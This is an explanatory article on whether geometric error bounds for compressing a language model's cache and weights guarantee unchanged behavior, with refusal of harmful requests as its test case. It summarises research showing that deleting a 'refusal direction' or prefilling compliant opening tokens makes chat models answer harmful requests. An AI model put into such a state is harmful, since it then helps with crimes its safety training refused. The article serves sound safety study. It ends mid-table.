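# Do geometric error bounds on a compressed language model guarantee that it behaves the same?

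## What is compressed inside a language model, and what counts as unchanged behavior?

Compressing a language model means storing its numbers in fewer bits, or its vectors in fewer dimensions, so that it needs less memory and runs faster. For some methods, mathematicians have proved limits on the resulting error, called distortion bounds. Random projection multiplies each vector by a random matrix to get a shorter one. Random rotation multiplies it by a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles but spreads large coordinates over all the others, so that rounding afterwards causes less error. Vector quantization rounds a whole vector to one of a small set of stored vectors. Distortion is the geometric error that compression introduces in a vector, or in an inner product of two vectors, and is usually measured as an expected squared error. A distortion bound holds for every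 input vector, though often only on average over the method's random choices.

Distortion bounds limit changes in lengths and angles, but people who use a language model care about what it writes, including whether its answers are right and whether it refuses to help with a crime. It is not obvious that limiting the geometric error also limits changes in the model's text.

### From text to vectors and back

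A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the usual design of a language model, the transformer, in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. The model first looks up a vector for each token, then passes it through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Below, "the model's internal state" means the residual stream, which is one long list of numbers for each token position. A layer has two main parts. A feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately, and attention is the only part that brings in information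 from other positions.

Attention works with three vectors per position, which the layer gets by multiplying the internal state by three trained matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the layer takes the inner product of that token's query with the key of every token so far and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The results are the attention scores. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which turns them into positive attention weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the whole operation as

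softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product has variance d. Without the division, a large d would therefore give large scores, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

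After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, here "all". Sampling picks a word at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about a third of the time.

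### Why the cache fills the memory

Each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The model therefore stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes on language-model engineering, has calculated the cache's size for Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. For each token, the model stores a key and a value for each of 8 heads in each of 36 layers. Each key or value contains 128 two-byte numbers, so the cache takes 144 KiB per token. It takes 4.5 GiB for a text of 32,768 tokens and 36 GiB for eight users with texts that long. The weights, the trained numbers in the model's matrices, need only about 15 GiB at the same precision. A server can load them once for all users, but each conversation needs its own cache. The cache also slows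 generation because the hardware has to read all of it for every new token.

The amount of cache memory each token needs varies a good deal between models. By Raschka's count, Gemma 4 31B adds 850 KiB per token until it starts discarding old entries. DeepSeek V3, which is designed to store keys and values together in compressed form, adds 68.6 KiB, and the growing part of DeepSeek V4-Pro's cache adds under 10 KiB. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a large cache to roughly a quarter of its size.

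### Rounding to sixteen levels

Quantization rounds each coordinate to one of a small set of values. The bit-width is the number of bits stored per coordinate, and four bits can label 16 values. The simplest scheme finds the smallest and largest coordinates in a group, divides the range between them into 15 equal steps to get 16 values, and rounds each coordinate to the nearest one. It then stores a 4-bit label for each coordinate, plus the step size and smallest coordinate for the group.

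The numbers −0.20, 0.10, 0.25 and 14.80 span a range of 15, so 16 evenly spaced levels are 1.0 apart, at −0.20, 0.80, 1.80 and so on up to 14.80.

| Original | One shared scale | Outlier on its own scale |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 14.80 | 14.80 | 14.80 |

With one shared scale, the three small numbers all become the same value, and two of them change sign. If they had their own scale, its steps would be 0.03, and the numbers would stay distinct and keep their signs.

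The distortion is still low overall, with a squared error of 0.29 against a squared length of 219 for the whole vector, or 0.13%. But the same error is 2.6 times the squared length of the three small numbers alone. If the model depends on information in those small coordinates, a relative error of 0.13% doesn't show that the information was preserved.

Real models contain such outliers. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, call each coordinate of a key or value vector a channel, and note that a small fraction of channels, the outlier channels, have far wider ranges than the rest. If a whole layer shares one scale, the channel with the widest range sets the step size for every channel. Engineers can instead use one scale per token, per channel or per group of, say, 64 channels. Finer scales reduce the distortion but take some extra memory to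 store.

Engineers apply this arithmetic to both the weights and the cache. They round the weights once, before anyone uses the model, so the rounding error is the same for every prompt. Kaya (2026) reports in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of this sort, often made by a third party with a single command. Cache rounding leaves the weights unchanged (Xu and colleagues keep them at 16 bits) and rounds keys and values as the model produces them. The error therefore depends on the prompt, and each new token depends on all the keys and values rounded so far. Distortion bounds for stored vectors apply most directly to the cache. Experiments on rounded weights are still evidence about how models respond to small errors, but those errors enter the computation at a different place.

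### Four meanings of "unchanged"

When someone reports that a compressed model is "unchanged", the claim could be any of four.

Calling a compressed model "unchanged" could mean that every stored vector, or every inner product with a query, is the same up to a small error. A distortion bound guarantees this.

Unchanged behavior could mean that the compressed model's output distribution, its probabilities for the next token, is nearly the same as the original's. The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens w of P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)), where P is the original model's distribution and Q is the compressed model's. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different.

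A claim of unchanged behavior could be about an average score. On benchmarks, this is the share of correct answers. On ordinary text, it is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better.

Unchanged behavior could instead mean that the compressed copy makes the same decision as the original on each prompt. A flip is a decision that differs between the two, and a refusal flip is a refusal that becomes compliance.

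If the vectors agreed exactly, every other kind of agreement would follow. Approximate agreement does not guarantee this, as the four-word example shows. If compression lowers the logit of "all" by 0.2 and raises that of "the" by 0.2, the KL divergence is only about 0.015, but greedy decoding now picks "the". If compression instead raises the logit of "all" by 2, the divergence is about 0.46, thirty times larger, but the greedy choice stays the same.

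In practice too, compression can change many of a model's replies while barely changing its average likelihood. Kaya made 8-bit copies of three small chat models, a mild compression. On reference text, their average log-likelihood per token moved by at most 0.002. Kaya then gave the originals and copies the same harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in, and decoded greedily. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' replies matched the originals word for word. The judged label, harmful or not, changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. Kaya ran two of the original models twice, and both reproduced their own text every time, so run-to-run noise was not the cause. The labels changed in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, within the statistical error.

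Kaya concludes that a single changed label is poor evidence of a real effect and that the rate should be compared instead. That is reasonable when asking whether compression makes a model less safe overall. Requiring the same decision on every prompt is a demanding standard, and even an 8-bit copy fails it when the prompts are close to the boundary. Yet people tend to have this standard in mind when they hear that a theorem guarantees the compressed model is "the same". The question is therefore whether a bound on the vectors guarantees the same decisions.

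### Refusals as the test case

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. Refusal is a hard test for compression because it is close to a yes-or-no decision and is rare in ordinary use. If one request in a thousand calls for a refusal, a compressed copy that lost every refusal would still agree with the original on 99.9% of requests. Xu and colleagues write, "Refusal is a behavior, not a likelihood". Some compressed models lose refusals, and researchers partly know where in the model refusals originate.

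The best-known finding is the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, recorded the internal state at the tokens just after the instruction, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave a candidate vector for each layer and token position, and they kept the vector r that worked best on separate validation prompts. They then deleted the component along r by replacing every internal state x with x − r̂r̂ᵀx, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This made the models answer harmful requests that they otherwise refused. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

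Later work suggests that refusal involves more than the "single" direction in that title. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to find several refusal directions that work independently, along with cones of directions that each control refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including unsafe requests, unanswerable ones and harmless ones that models wrongly refuse. The typical cosine between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, so they were far from identical, but pushing the model's state along any of them raised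 refusals in much the same way, on harmful and harmless prompts alike.

Whether refusal depends on one direction or a handful probably matters little for compression. Either is a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions, and a bound on the total squared error does not determine what share of the error falls there.

Refusal also depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They then measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model, the version before safety training, at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger in the first few tokens than later on. When they forced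 the Llama-2 base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they forced the chat models to begin with a few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. So in these models, a flip in one or two early tokens can decide the whole reply.

How far this holds depends on training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training scheme that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at positions 20 to 100 of the reply. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering tend to open with words like "Okay" or "Alright" whether or not they go on to refuse. Even so, the decision to refuse seems to form early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier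 on the internal state at the first token of the reasoning in four open models. It separated eventual refusals from compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance. For reasoning models, comparing the opening words of the original and the compressed copy would therefore miss most lost refusals.

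## What do the theorems on projection, rotation and vector quantization promise?

In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that a linear map can squeeze a finite set of points into surprisingly few dimensions while keeping every distance between them nearly intact. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features*, give the lemma in this form. Take any n points, in a space of any dimension, and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1. If p is at least of the order of ln(n)/(ε² − ε³), there is a linear map f into p dimensions such that every pair of points x and x′ satisfies

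(1 − ε)‖x − x′‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − x′‖²

The condition on p does not depend on the original dimension. A matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/p works as f with high probability, so there is no need to search for one.

The points are fixed before the matrix is chosen. No single matrix works for every set of points, because any linear map into fewer dimensions sends some nonzero vectors to zero.

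The proof has three steps. First, each coordinate of the projected difference f(x) − f(x′) is Gaussian with variance ‖x − x′‖²/p, so the expected squared distance after projection equals the original squared distance. Second, the chance that a sum of p squared Gaussians differs from its mean by more than a fraction ε is at most 2·exp(−(p/4)(ε² − ε³)). Third, n points form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the chances for each pair. That sum is below 1 once p exceeds 8 ln(n)/(ε² − ε³). Many texts leave out the ε³ and write 8 ln(n)/ε².

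### The lemma applied to a cache

In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, each attention head has 100,000 keys. Keeping the squared distances between them within 10% of their original values requires about 9,210 dimensions by the simpler formula and about 10,230 by the full one. A typical key has 128 dimensions, so following the lemma would make each key more than 70 times longer.

Solving the simpler formula for ε with p = 128 gives about 0.85, so a squared distance could shrink to 15% of its true value or nearly double. The full formula gives no guarantee at 128 dimensions. It requires at least 622 dimensions for 100,000 points at any tolerance below 1, because ε² − ε³ never exceeds 4/27.

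Attention uses inner products, and preserving them takes slightly more dimensions. Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, prove a bound for n vectors of length at most 1. With 12 ln(n)/(ε² − ε³) dimensions, every inner product is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − 1/n. For the same 100,000 keys and ε = 0.1, that is about 15,350 dimensions.

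These formulas give a sufficient number of dimensions, and a particular set of keys may need fewer. But some sets provably need this many, up to a constant factor. The lemma requires so many dimensions because it covers all five billion pairs at once. For one pair, the relative error in the squared distance has a standard deviation of √(2/p), which is only 12.5% at 128 dimensions.

So the lemma offers little support for shortening keys that are already this short. Random matrices are still useful in cache compression because they make it possible to keep all the dimensions and store very few bits for each.

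### One sign per coordinate

The simplest case is the Quantized Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform (QJL), which *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) uses as a component of its method. QJL multiplies a d-dimensional key x of length 1 by a d × d matrix S of independent standard Gaussian numbers and stores only the signs of the result. The query y stays at full precision.

Each row s of S is a random direction, and the stored bit records the sign of s·x. Multiplying that sign by s·y and by √(π/2) gives a very noisy estimate of the inner product ⟨x, y⟩, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over random choices of s is exactly ⟨x, y⟩. QJL takes the mean of d such estimates, which is also unbiased and has variance at most (π/(2d))‖y‖².

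At d = 128 and with a query of length 1, that allows a standard deviation of 0.11, slightly more than the typical size of the inner product between two unrelated unit vectors (about 0.09). One-bit signs alone can therefore pick out a key that closely matches the query, but they don't reliably distinguish the other keys from one another.

### TurboQuant, step by step

To keep outliers like the earlier 14.80 from spoiling the rounding, TurboQuant rotates first.

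The method stores the vector's length as an ordinary floating-point number and divides it out, which leaves a unit vector x. It then multiplies x by a random orthogonal matrix R. Rx is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever x was. The rounding step therefore works on random points on a sphere instead of unknown data, which makes a guarantee for every vector possible. In d dimensions, each coordinate t of Rx has a density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). This is a rescaled Beta distribution, and for large d it is close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For example, if d is 128, even a unit vector with all its length in one coordinate will, after rotation, typically have coordinates about 0.09 in size.

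Since the distribution is known, Zandieh and colleagues can compute in advance the 2ᵇ rounding values with the lowest expected squared error. These are ±0.80/√d for one bit, and ±0.453/√d and ±1.51/√d for two bits. TurboQuant rounds each rotated coordinate to the nearest value and stores that value's b-bit label. To decode, it looks up the values and undoes the rotation.

A rotation preserves lengths, so the error in the decoded vector x̂ is exactly as long as the rounding error in the rotated one. The expected squared error is therefore d times the expected squared error of a single coordinate. For one to four bits, Zandieh and colleagues solved for this numerically. For more bits they used a classical formula for fine rounding, which gives

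E‖x − x̂‖² ≤ (√3·π/2)·4⁻ᵇ ≈ 2.72·4⁻ᵇ

Each additional bit cuts the bound to a quarter.

Vectors decoded this way give biased inner products. With one bit per coordinate, the inner product of x̂ with a query y averages 2/π, or 64%, of the true value. The bias shrinks as the number of bits grows, but Zandieh and colleagues also designed a second version without it. That version uses b − 1 bits per coordinate for the procedure above, computes the residual x − x̂, and uses the last bit to store the residual's QJL signs. It also stores the residual's length. The residual is short, and QJL's variance is proportional to the squared length of the vector it encodes, so the expected squared error of the inner product is at most (π/2d)‖y‖² times the squared error of the first stage.

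*Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (Ann, Lee and Oh, 2026) recomputes the published squared errors to more digits and gets 0.0345 at three bits instead of 0.03. The 4-bit inner-product value depends on that number, so it should be about 0.054/d rather than 0.047/d. The table is for vectors of length 1.

| Bits per coordinate | Squared error, published | Squared error, recomputed | Lower bound for any method | Inner-product error, published | Inner-product error, from recomputed values |
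|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.363 | 0.25 | 1.57/d | 1.57/d |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.0625 | 0.56/d | 0.57/d |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.0345 | 0.0156 | 0.18/d | 0.18/d |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0095 | 0.0039 | 0.047/d | 0.054/d |

The one-bit value, 0.36, has a better proof elsewhere. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) points out that TurboQuant's general bound at one bit is 0.68, and that TurboQuant states the tighter 0.36 without a full proof. DRIVE, a one-bit method that some of the same researchers published in 2021, came with a proof that the error is exactly (1 − 2/π)(1 − 1/d), which is just under 0.364.

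### How much better could any method do?

The lower bound in the table is 4⁻ᵇ. Zandieh and colleagues prove that for any quantizer with b bits per coordinate, some unit vector has an expected squared error at least that large. They first show that a randomized quantizer's expected error on its worst input is at least the average error of the best deterministic quantizer on random points from the sphere. Shannon's rate-distortion theory then gives a lower bound on that average error when bd bits are used to describe all d coordinates.

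A bound on inner-product error follows. The squared errors along the d coordinate axes add up to the total squared error, so at least one axis must have a squared error of at least 4⁻ᵇ/d. The inner product with a unit-length query along that axis has the same squared error.

TurboQuant's squared error is thus within a factor of about 2.7 of the best possible, and Zandieh and colleagues give the same factor in the version presented at the ICLR 2026 conference. At one bit the factor is only 1.45. Ann and colleagues found that the proof of the lower bound is flawed because it uses an entropy formula that does not apply to points confined to the surface of a sphere, which has no volume. Their repaired bound is roughly a tenth lower than the original at 100 dimensions and four bits, and the difference vanishes as the dimension grows. They also reduced the 4-bit squared error from 0.0095 to 0.0071,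 closer to the lower bound, by rounding rotated coordinates in blocks of three instead of one at a time.

Haris and Onak prove a related limit on memory. Any algorithm that reproduces attention outputs to within a constant factor, on every possible input and with probability at least 9/10, needs on the order of nd bits for n tokens, provided d is at least on the order of log n. A compressor that has to handle arbitrary keys can therefore save bits per coordinate, but its cache must still grow with the text.

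All these lower bounds concern hard inputs. Real keys have structure, and a method fitted to that structure might do better on them, though its guarantee would no longer cover every vector. Methods whose guarantees cover every vector can't reduce distortion much further at a given bit-width.

### Rescaling instead of correcting

Two older methods remove the bias with less overhead than TurboQuant. EDEN, which extended DRIVE to more bits in 2022, rotates and rounds in nearly the same way as TurboQuant, then multiplies the decoded vector by one stored number chosen to make inner products right on average. Ben-Basat and colleagues show that the first version of TurboQuant is EDEN with that number fixed at 1.

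RaBitQ, developed for database search, also rotates each vector first. It then rounds to an evenly spaced grid and, like EDEN, corrects the result with one stored factor per vector.

Ann and colleagues derived an exact formula for the error of such rescaled estimates. For unit vectors x and y with true inner product η, the expected squared error is (1 − η²)/(d − 1) times the average squared tangent of the angle between x and its decoded version. At four bits this comes to 0.0096/(d − 1) for EDEN and 0.0117/(d − 1) for RaBitQ, roughly a fifth of TurboQuant's corrected value. TurboQuant's error is larger because it uses a whole bit for the signs. Because of the factor 1 − η², the error also shrinks when the key and query point in almost the same direction.

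### What "worst case" means

Zandieh and colleagues describe their bounds as holding for worst-case vectors, which sounds as if nothing worse could happen. Ann and colleagues write out the quantity that the bound limits:

max over x of E‖x − x̂‖², with the average E taken over random rotations R

The bound averages each vector's error over random rotations, then takes the maximum over vectors. It guarantees that every vector's error is small on average, but every individual rotation still gives some vectors a large error. Suppose d is 128 and a fixed rotation R turns x into (1, 0, 0, …, 0). With two bits, the largest rounding value is 1.51/√128, or 0.13, so the 1 becomes 0.13. Each of the 127 zeros becomes 0.04 or −0.04. The squared error is about 0.95, eight times the 0.117 in the table.

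A key is very unlikely to be such a vector by accident. If x does not depend on R, the squared error is a sum of 128 nearly independent contributions, so it will usually be close to its average. The bound on squared error is therefore a fairly good guide to the error on a single vector, unless someone who knows R chooses inputs to exploit it.

The error in an inner product with one particular query does not average out in this way. *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* (Gao, Gou and colleagues, 2026) describes how both methods draw one rotation R, store it and apply it to all vectors, so in practice a server never averages over rotations. "Unbiased" means that the errors average to zero over many draws of R. Once R is fixed, if compression makes the inner product of a certain key and query 0.04 too low, it will be 0.04 too low every time that pair comes up.

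The proofs also fix x and y before drawing R. In a running model, the keys and queries of later layers depend on the rounding errors of earlier ones, so if the layers share R, those keys and queries depend on R too. The theorems don't cover this dependence, though it may well be harmless.

Deployed systems also differ from the proofs in how they rotate vectors. Multiplying by a fully random rotation is slow, so Ben-Basat and colleagues note that both EDEN and TurboQuant recommend a faster substitute, the randomized Hadamard transform. It flips the signs of the coordinates at random and then multiplies by a fixed matrix whose entries are all ±1/√d. On ordinary inputs it is about as accurate as a fully random rotation. But if a unit vector has two equal nonzero coordinates and zeros elsewhere, half of its transformed coordinates are exactly zero and the other half are ±√2/√d, whatever the random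 signs. This distribution is very different from the bell curve that the rounding values fit. Ben-Basat and colleagues confirm that the near-unbiasedness fails on adversarial inputs, and report that applying the transform twice provably makes the bias vanish as the dimension grows.

### Small compared with what?

The errors in the table are relative to the lengths of the vectors. For a key of length ‖x‖ and a query of length ‖y‖, the standard deviation of the inner-product error is multiplied by ‖x‖·‖y‖. A bound of 0.054/d can therefore correspond to a tiny or a large absolute error, depending on the lengths of the model's keys and queries.

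As in the four-number example, an error that is small for the whole vector can be large for its small coordinates. Suppose a 128-dimensional key has one coordinate of 14.80 and 127 small ones, about half at −0.20 and the rest at 0.20. Rounding the coordinates to 16 evenly spaced levels without rotation turns all the small ones into −0.20 and causes a squared error of about 10. Rotation and TurboQuant's 4-bit values reduce the expected squared error to about 2.1. That is 0.95% of the key's squared length, as the theorem requires, but almost all of it falls on the 127 small coordinates. Their squares add up to only 5.1, so the error on them is about 42% of that total.

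In their tests on language models, Zandieh and colleagues limited this error by quantizing 32 outlier channels separately from the other 96. The theorem applies to each group, but the benefit comes from knowing which channels are large, and distortion bounds don't identify them.

### One key or all of them

TurboQuant's inner-product theorem bounds the average squared error for one key and one query. But a model compares each query with every key in the cache, and a single large error could matter.

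With four bits and 128 dimensions, the corrected constant gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 for the error in the inner product of two unit vectors. If the errors are Gaussian, the largest of n errors averages at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations. For 100,000 keys, this bound is 4.8 standard deviations, or about 0.10, slightly more than the typical magnitude of the inner product of two unrelated unit vectors.

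This result depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. If we know only the variance, we can use Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of an error of t standard deviations or more by 1/t². To be 99% sure that the error stays within a limit for all 100,000 keys, we then have to set the limit at more than 3,000 standard deviations, which is an error of about 65 in a quantity that can't be larger than 1.

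RaBitQ's guarantee is stronger in this respect. It ensures that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for a number of bits per coordinate of the order of

log( log(1/δ) / (d·ε²) )

Noga Alon and Bo'az Klartag showed in 2017 that this is the best possible trade-off over a wide range of ε and δ. Because δ is inside two logarithms, reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% takes only about half a bit more per coordinate, compared with 3.3 bits using Chebyshev's inequality and TurboQuant's variance bound. *TurboQuant* calls RaBitQ's guarantees "suboptimal", but Gao and colleagues, who developed RaBitQ, reject this description and point to this result. Gao, Gou and colleagues also describe the guarantee as asymptotically optimal in their earlier paper on RaBitQ, and *RaanA* (2025) applies it to the quantization of language models.

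Gao and colleagues appear to be right about the mathematics, but part of the gap was in the analysis rather than the algorithm. Ann and colleagues later proved that TurboQuant and EDEN reach the same optimal trade-off as long as (1/ε)·log(1/δ) is at most on the order of d. RaBitQ's proof also covers smaller errors than this condition allows.

With a bound of this type, one can make δ small enough to cover every key in the cache and still get a useful limit. This is the closest quantization comes to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which controls all pairs of points at once. The probability is still over the random choice of rotation.

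### Rotation without a theorem

Random rotation is much more common than a proven distortion bound, and many systems that rotate before rounding have no such bound. QuaRot, a 2024 method by Ashkboos and colleagues, builds Hadamard rotations into a language model that cancel out, so at full precision the rotated model computes exactly the same outputs as the original. QuaRot then rounds weights, internal vectors and cache to four bits, and the evidence that this does little harm comes from tests. KIVI, a popular cache quantizer that uses separate scales for channels and tokens and does not rotate, also lacks formal guarantees, as Zandieh and colleagues remark. This doesn't make either method worse, since a bound on every possible vector has little to do with how well a method handles the vectors a model actually produces.

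Where a bound exists, it involves a vector, sometimes a second vector to compare it with, their dimension, a number of bits and a random matrix, but no softmax, layers, vocabulary or prompt. The proofs assume nothing about where the vectors came from, so bounds first proved for sending gradients between computers (EDEN) or searching databases (RaBitQ) apply unchanged to a KV cache. For the same reason, the bounds can't be used to tell one model from another. A chat model that refuses harmful requests and a copy with the refusal direction deleted have keys of the same dimension, so TurboQuant's theorem gives the same numbers for both.

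"Near-optimal" means that TurboQuant's distortion is close to the lowest that any method could guarantee at the same bit-width, and doesn't refer to the model. At two bits per coordinate, even the best possible quantizer would leave an expected squared error of about 6% on some vectors. Whether a model can tolerate that error depends on what it computes from those vectors.

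## How does an error in a stored key change what the model attends to?

A key affects attention only through its scores. If compression replaces the key kᵢ of token i with k̂ᵢ, the token's score for a query q changes by

eᵢ = q·(k̂ᵢ − kᵢ)/√d

The softmax exponentiates the scores, so this error multiplies the token's weight by exp(eᵢ) before normalization. Dividing by the new total gives the weight after compression:

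wᵢ′ = wᵢ·exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ·exp(eⱼ)

Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and compression raises the second token's score by 0.6. Since exp(0.6) is 1.82, the 0.3 becomes 0.55 and the total becomes 1.25, so the new weights are 0.40, 0.44 and 0.16. The second token now has the largest weight. If compression had raised all three scores by 0.6, the factor of 1.82 would have cancelled and the weights would not have changed.

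Only differences between score errors affect the attention weights, because the ratio of two tokens' weights changes by a factor of exp(eᵢ − eⱼ), where eᵢ and eⱼ are the errors in their scores. If no score is off by more than ε, no weight can change by more than a factor of exp(2ε), which is 1.22 for ε = 0.1 and 7.4 for ε = 1.

### The lengths of keys and queries

At three bits, TurboQuant with the QJL correction estimates the inner product of two unit vectors with an expected squared error of about 0.18/d. For d = 128, that is a standard deviation of 0.0375. An attention score is the inner product divided by √128, so the standard deviation of its error is about 0.0033. For a query q and key k of any length, it is about 0.0033·‖q‖·‖k‖.

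If the product of the two lengths is 100, the standard deviation of the error is 0.33, and an error of that size multiplies the token's unnormalized weight by 1.4. If the product is 1,000, the standard deviation is 3.3 and the factor is 27. The relative bound is the same in both cases. Plain TurboQuant, without the correction, has less than half as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.00145 times the product if its error has no preferred direction.

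If the components of keys and queries had mean 0 and variance 1, as the usual argument for dividing by √d assumes, both lengths would be about 11 and their product 128. Real keys can be much longer. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) reports the length of every key that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, produced for a short technical prompt and a 128-token reply. The lengths ranged from 0.37 to 923, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 100, and the average length varied by a factor of 17 across layers. The product reaches 1,000 when a key of average length meets a query of length 25, or when the longest key meets a query of length 1.1.

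Models in the Qwen2.5 family are hard to compress. Domb, Sackstein and Solberg (2026), in *HyperQuant*, compressed the whole cache of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a long-context version, to four bits. They report an accuracy of about 22 decibels per vector, or a squared error of roughly 0.6% of the squared length, which is lower than TurboQuant's 0.95%. Yet perplexity rose from 7.25 to about 3,500. When they kept the keys of the first and last layers at 16 bits, perplexity was within 1% of the original. Boss, Voleti and colleagues (2026), in *OCTOPUS*, report that without this protection, perplexity exceeded 1,000 for every rotation-based method they tried on this model.

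Keys are easier to compress in some models than in others. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that the largest key values in some layers of Qwen2.5-7B are more than 250 times the median, while in Mistral the ratio peaks at around 10. Simple 4-bit rounding gave the Qwen model a perplexity of 18,079.

Errors are more likely to change the ranking of the tokens when long keys point in nearly the same direction. The scores are then close together, but the errors still grow with the full length of the keys. Length alone does not make the ranking less safe, because doubling the length of every key would double the gaps between scores along with the errors. It would also make the softmax sharper, so a change in the ranking would move more weight.

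Qwen2.5-7B seems to be such a case. *The fix the paper missed*, a web page for the open-source compression library TurboQuantDC, attributes 57% of the variance in the model's keys to the average key of each attention head. Subtracting this average μ from every key lowers every score by the same amount, q·μ/√d, so the attention weights don't change, but the vectors left to compress are shorter. The developer reports that this step alone reduced perplexity at three bits from 9,410 to 7.90. These figures come from a promotional page, but the algebra is right. TurboQuant's theorem gives the same percentage error bound with or without the subtraction.

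### Errors that average to zero

Softmax exponentiates attention scores, so score errors that average to zero still increase a key's weight on average, before normalization. An error of +1 multiplies the weight by 2.72 and an error of −1 multiplies it by 0.37, and the average of the two factors is 1.54. For a Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance σ², the average factor is exp(σ²/2).

This inflation cancels in the softmax if σ is the same for every key, as D'Alberto (2026) notes in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant*. But σ is proportional to the key's length, so long keys gain weight on average at the expense of short ones. The worst case is when the highest scores are also the noisiest.

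Even when σ is the same for every token, the cancellation holds only on average. Suppose one relevant token has a weight of 0.9 and several thousand irrelevant ones share the other 0.1. With σ = 2, the random factors on the irrelevant tokens average about exp(2), or 7.4, so their combined unnormalized weight grows to about 0.74. The relevant token gets a single random factor, which is as likely to be below 1 as above it. If that factor is exactly 1, the token's normalized weight falls from 0.9 to 0.55. With σ = 0.33, it would fall only to 0.895.

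Boss and colleagues ran a similar simulation, with one matching key hidden among about 2,000 random ones. At full precision, the matching key received 0.96 of the attention weight. At two bits, it received 0.92 with their own method, OCTOPUS, and between 0.33 and 0.87 with three other rotation-based methods. OCTOPUS rounds rotated coordinates in groups of three.

Noise can also change which token gets the most attention. If the top token's score is 1 higher than the runner-up's, it has 2.7 times the weight. If the two scores have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, their order reverses with probability Φ(−1/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The table uses the 3-bit TurboQuant error with the QJL correction and d = 128.

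| Query length × key length | Standard deviation of score error | Weight factor at one standard deviation | Average weight factor | Chance of losing a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.06 | 1.6% |
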